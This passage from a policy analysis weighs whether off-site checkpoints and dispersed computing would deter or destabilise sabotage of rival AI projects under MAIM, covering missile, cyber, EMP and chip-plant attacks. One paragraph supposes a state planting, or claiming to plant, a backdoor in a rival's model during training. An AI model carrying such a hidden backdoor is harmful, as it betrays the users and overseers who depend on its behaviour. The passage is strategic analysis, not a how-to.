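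Delaney gives a rough estimate of whether MAIM would work. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives 25 per cent. These are personal judgements, and he treats the steps as largely independent.

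Lost progress alone would rarely amount to the six months that Delaney requires, because the attacker would have to strike late in an unusually long run that had no off-site copy. Waiting for new capacity could easily take six months, with or without an off-site copy. Off-site copies would therefore seldom determine whether an attack met his threshold, but a second large cluster might.

### Other ways to attack

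An attacker who expects the checkpoint to survive has less reason to hit a single cluster and more reason to consider other methods.

Backups offer less protection against covert corruption, because routine copying spreads the damage to them. Covert corruption is also less provocative than a missile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes destroying data centres as a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and notes that even past acts of sabotage have typically occurred in wartime. But cyberattacks carry risks too. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

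Delaney suggests that China could hide a backdoor in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. If the developer couldn't disprove the claim, the armed forces might refuse to use the model for sensitive work. Every checkpoint saved since the supposed intrusion would be suspect too, however safely the developer had stored it. But sabotage can deter only if the other side knows it is possible, and an attacker that reveals how it got in helps the developer shut it out.

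Off-site copies can force an attacker to hit more sites at once. Suppose a developer has five equal clusters and trains its leading model on one of them. Without off-site copies, an attacker can destroy 60 days of progress by hitting that cluster at the end of day 60. If the other sites hold copies, the developer can resume training at one of them within days, and the attacker would have to destroy all five clusters to leave it with nowhere to train.

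Estimates of the number of targets in a serious attack vary. The quantitative model of strikes is based on several dozen, including data centres and chip plants. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr refers to hundreds of AI-related targets and doubts that the United States or China could hit them all in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Either number would make the attack far harder to present as a limited act of self-defence.

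Delaney also considers a nuclear explosion high above the United States. Its electromagnetic pulse could damage power grids and electronics across much of the country and set AI development back by years. A checkpoint stored on another continent should survive, but it would be of little immediate use if most US data centres had no power.

An attacker could also try to prevent the developer from replacing its cluster by attacking or blockading the plants that make advanced chips. Only a handful of these plants exist, and a checkpoint can't make up for their loss. But many are in Taiwan, so the attack would draw in another country. China would also harm its own AI industry, which depends on chips from the same supply chain. Such an attack works best years before superintelligence arrives, when a government has the least evidence that such a drastic step is needed.

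### Would protected checkpoints make a rivalry more stable?

The argument that a surviving checkpoint weakens the threat is simplest for a strike on a single cluster. If the developer has another cluster free, an off-site copy cuts the delay from 62 days to two. An attacker facing a fixed risk of retaliation would then have to value each day of delay 31 times as highly for the strike to be worthwhile. If no other cluster is available, the copy cuts the delay only from 330 days to 270, and the attacker would have to value each day 1.2 times as highly. Protected checkpoints therefore discourage limited strikes mainly when the developer has also spread out its computing capacity.

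Mazarr, of RAND, considers resilience more stable than threats of sabotage. In his account, the Cold War did not become open war because each side could still retaliate after a first strike, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, he argues, a first strike would instead be the normal response to a rival's progress. Each side would watch the other for an ambiguous moment of danger, and a mistake could start a war. He proposes pledges not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and broad measures to withstand attacks, including hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure and adding redundancy.

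In a related RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) ask how the United States could safely ride out the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that could give the first state to build it a large advantage. They recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AGI race unfolds, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

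Off-site checkpoints fit this approach well because they protect a developer without threatening anyone. But unlike a missile submarine, which can retaliate on its own if it survives a first strike, a surviving checkpoint is useless until someone loads it onto a suitable cluster. A strategy that protected checkpoints but left nearly all the chips on a few campuses would still give an attacker a strong reason to hit those campuses.

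Protected checkpoints could also make a crisis more dangerous by encouraging an earlier or larger strike. In the example with a small surviving cluster, if the developer has no off-site copy, an attacker does the most damage by waiting until the end of the run, which leaves time to gather evidence and negotiate. If the developer has a recent copy, the attacker has to strike before about day 63 to cause the full eight-month delay. It might then attack early, on weaker evidence, or choose a much larger strike to destroy the spare capacity as well.

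Hendrycks and Khoja would probably add that a developer who feels safe from sabotage has less reason to slow down or accept inspections. They want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable to each other, and warn that a race between secretive, heavily hardened projects would invite panic. This counts against off-site copies only if the threat of sabotage would restrain the race, which Wildeford and Delaney doubt.

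On balance, off-site copies probably make a rivalry slightly more stable. They make it harder to gain months from a single strike, and the larger attacks that would still work are far riskier for the attacker. The pressure to strike early matters mostly once a state is close to attacking. Dispersed computing capacity would have a much bigger effect than copies alone, but it costs billions of dollars and takes years to build.

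Threats of retaliation can also help protect the machines themselves, which copies of a checkpoint can't do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap in American policy. It recommends committing to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. The detailed plans would stay mostly secret, and a short public statement would leave rivals partly uncertain about the response.

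Such commitments may not work during a war that has begun for other reasons. World Economic Forum (2026) describes Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf as the first in modern conflict to make large commercial data centres explicit targets. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. So a state at war may bomb data centres for reasons other than stopping an AI project, and off-site copies wouldn't discourage an attacker who wanted to disrupt ordinary computing.

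Copies can discourage an attack only if the attacker believes they exist. A government that assumes a training run has no backup may strike to destroy months of progress, even though an intact copy exists on another continent. The developer could reduce this risk by announcing that it keeps distant copies and regularly tests restoring them, without revealing where they are. It could also let a trusted third party confirm this, since a rival might otherwise dismiss the announcement as a bluff.
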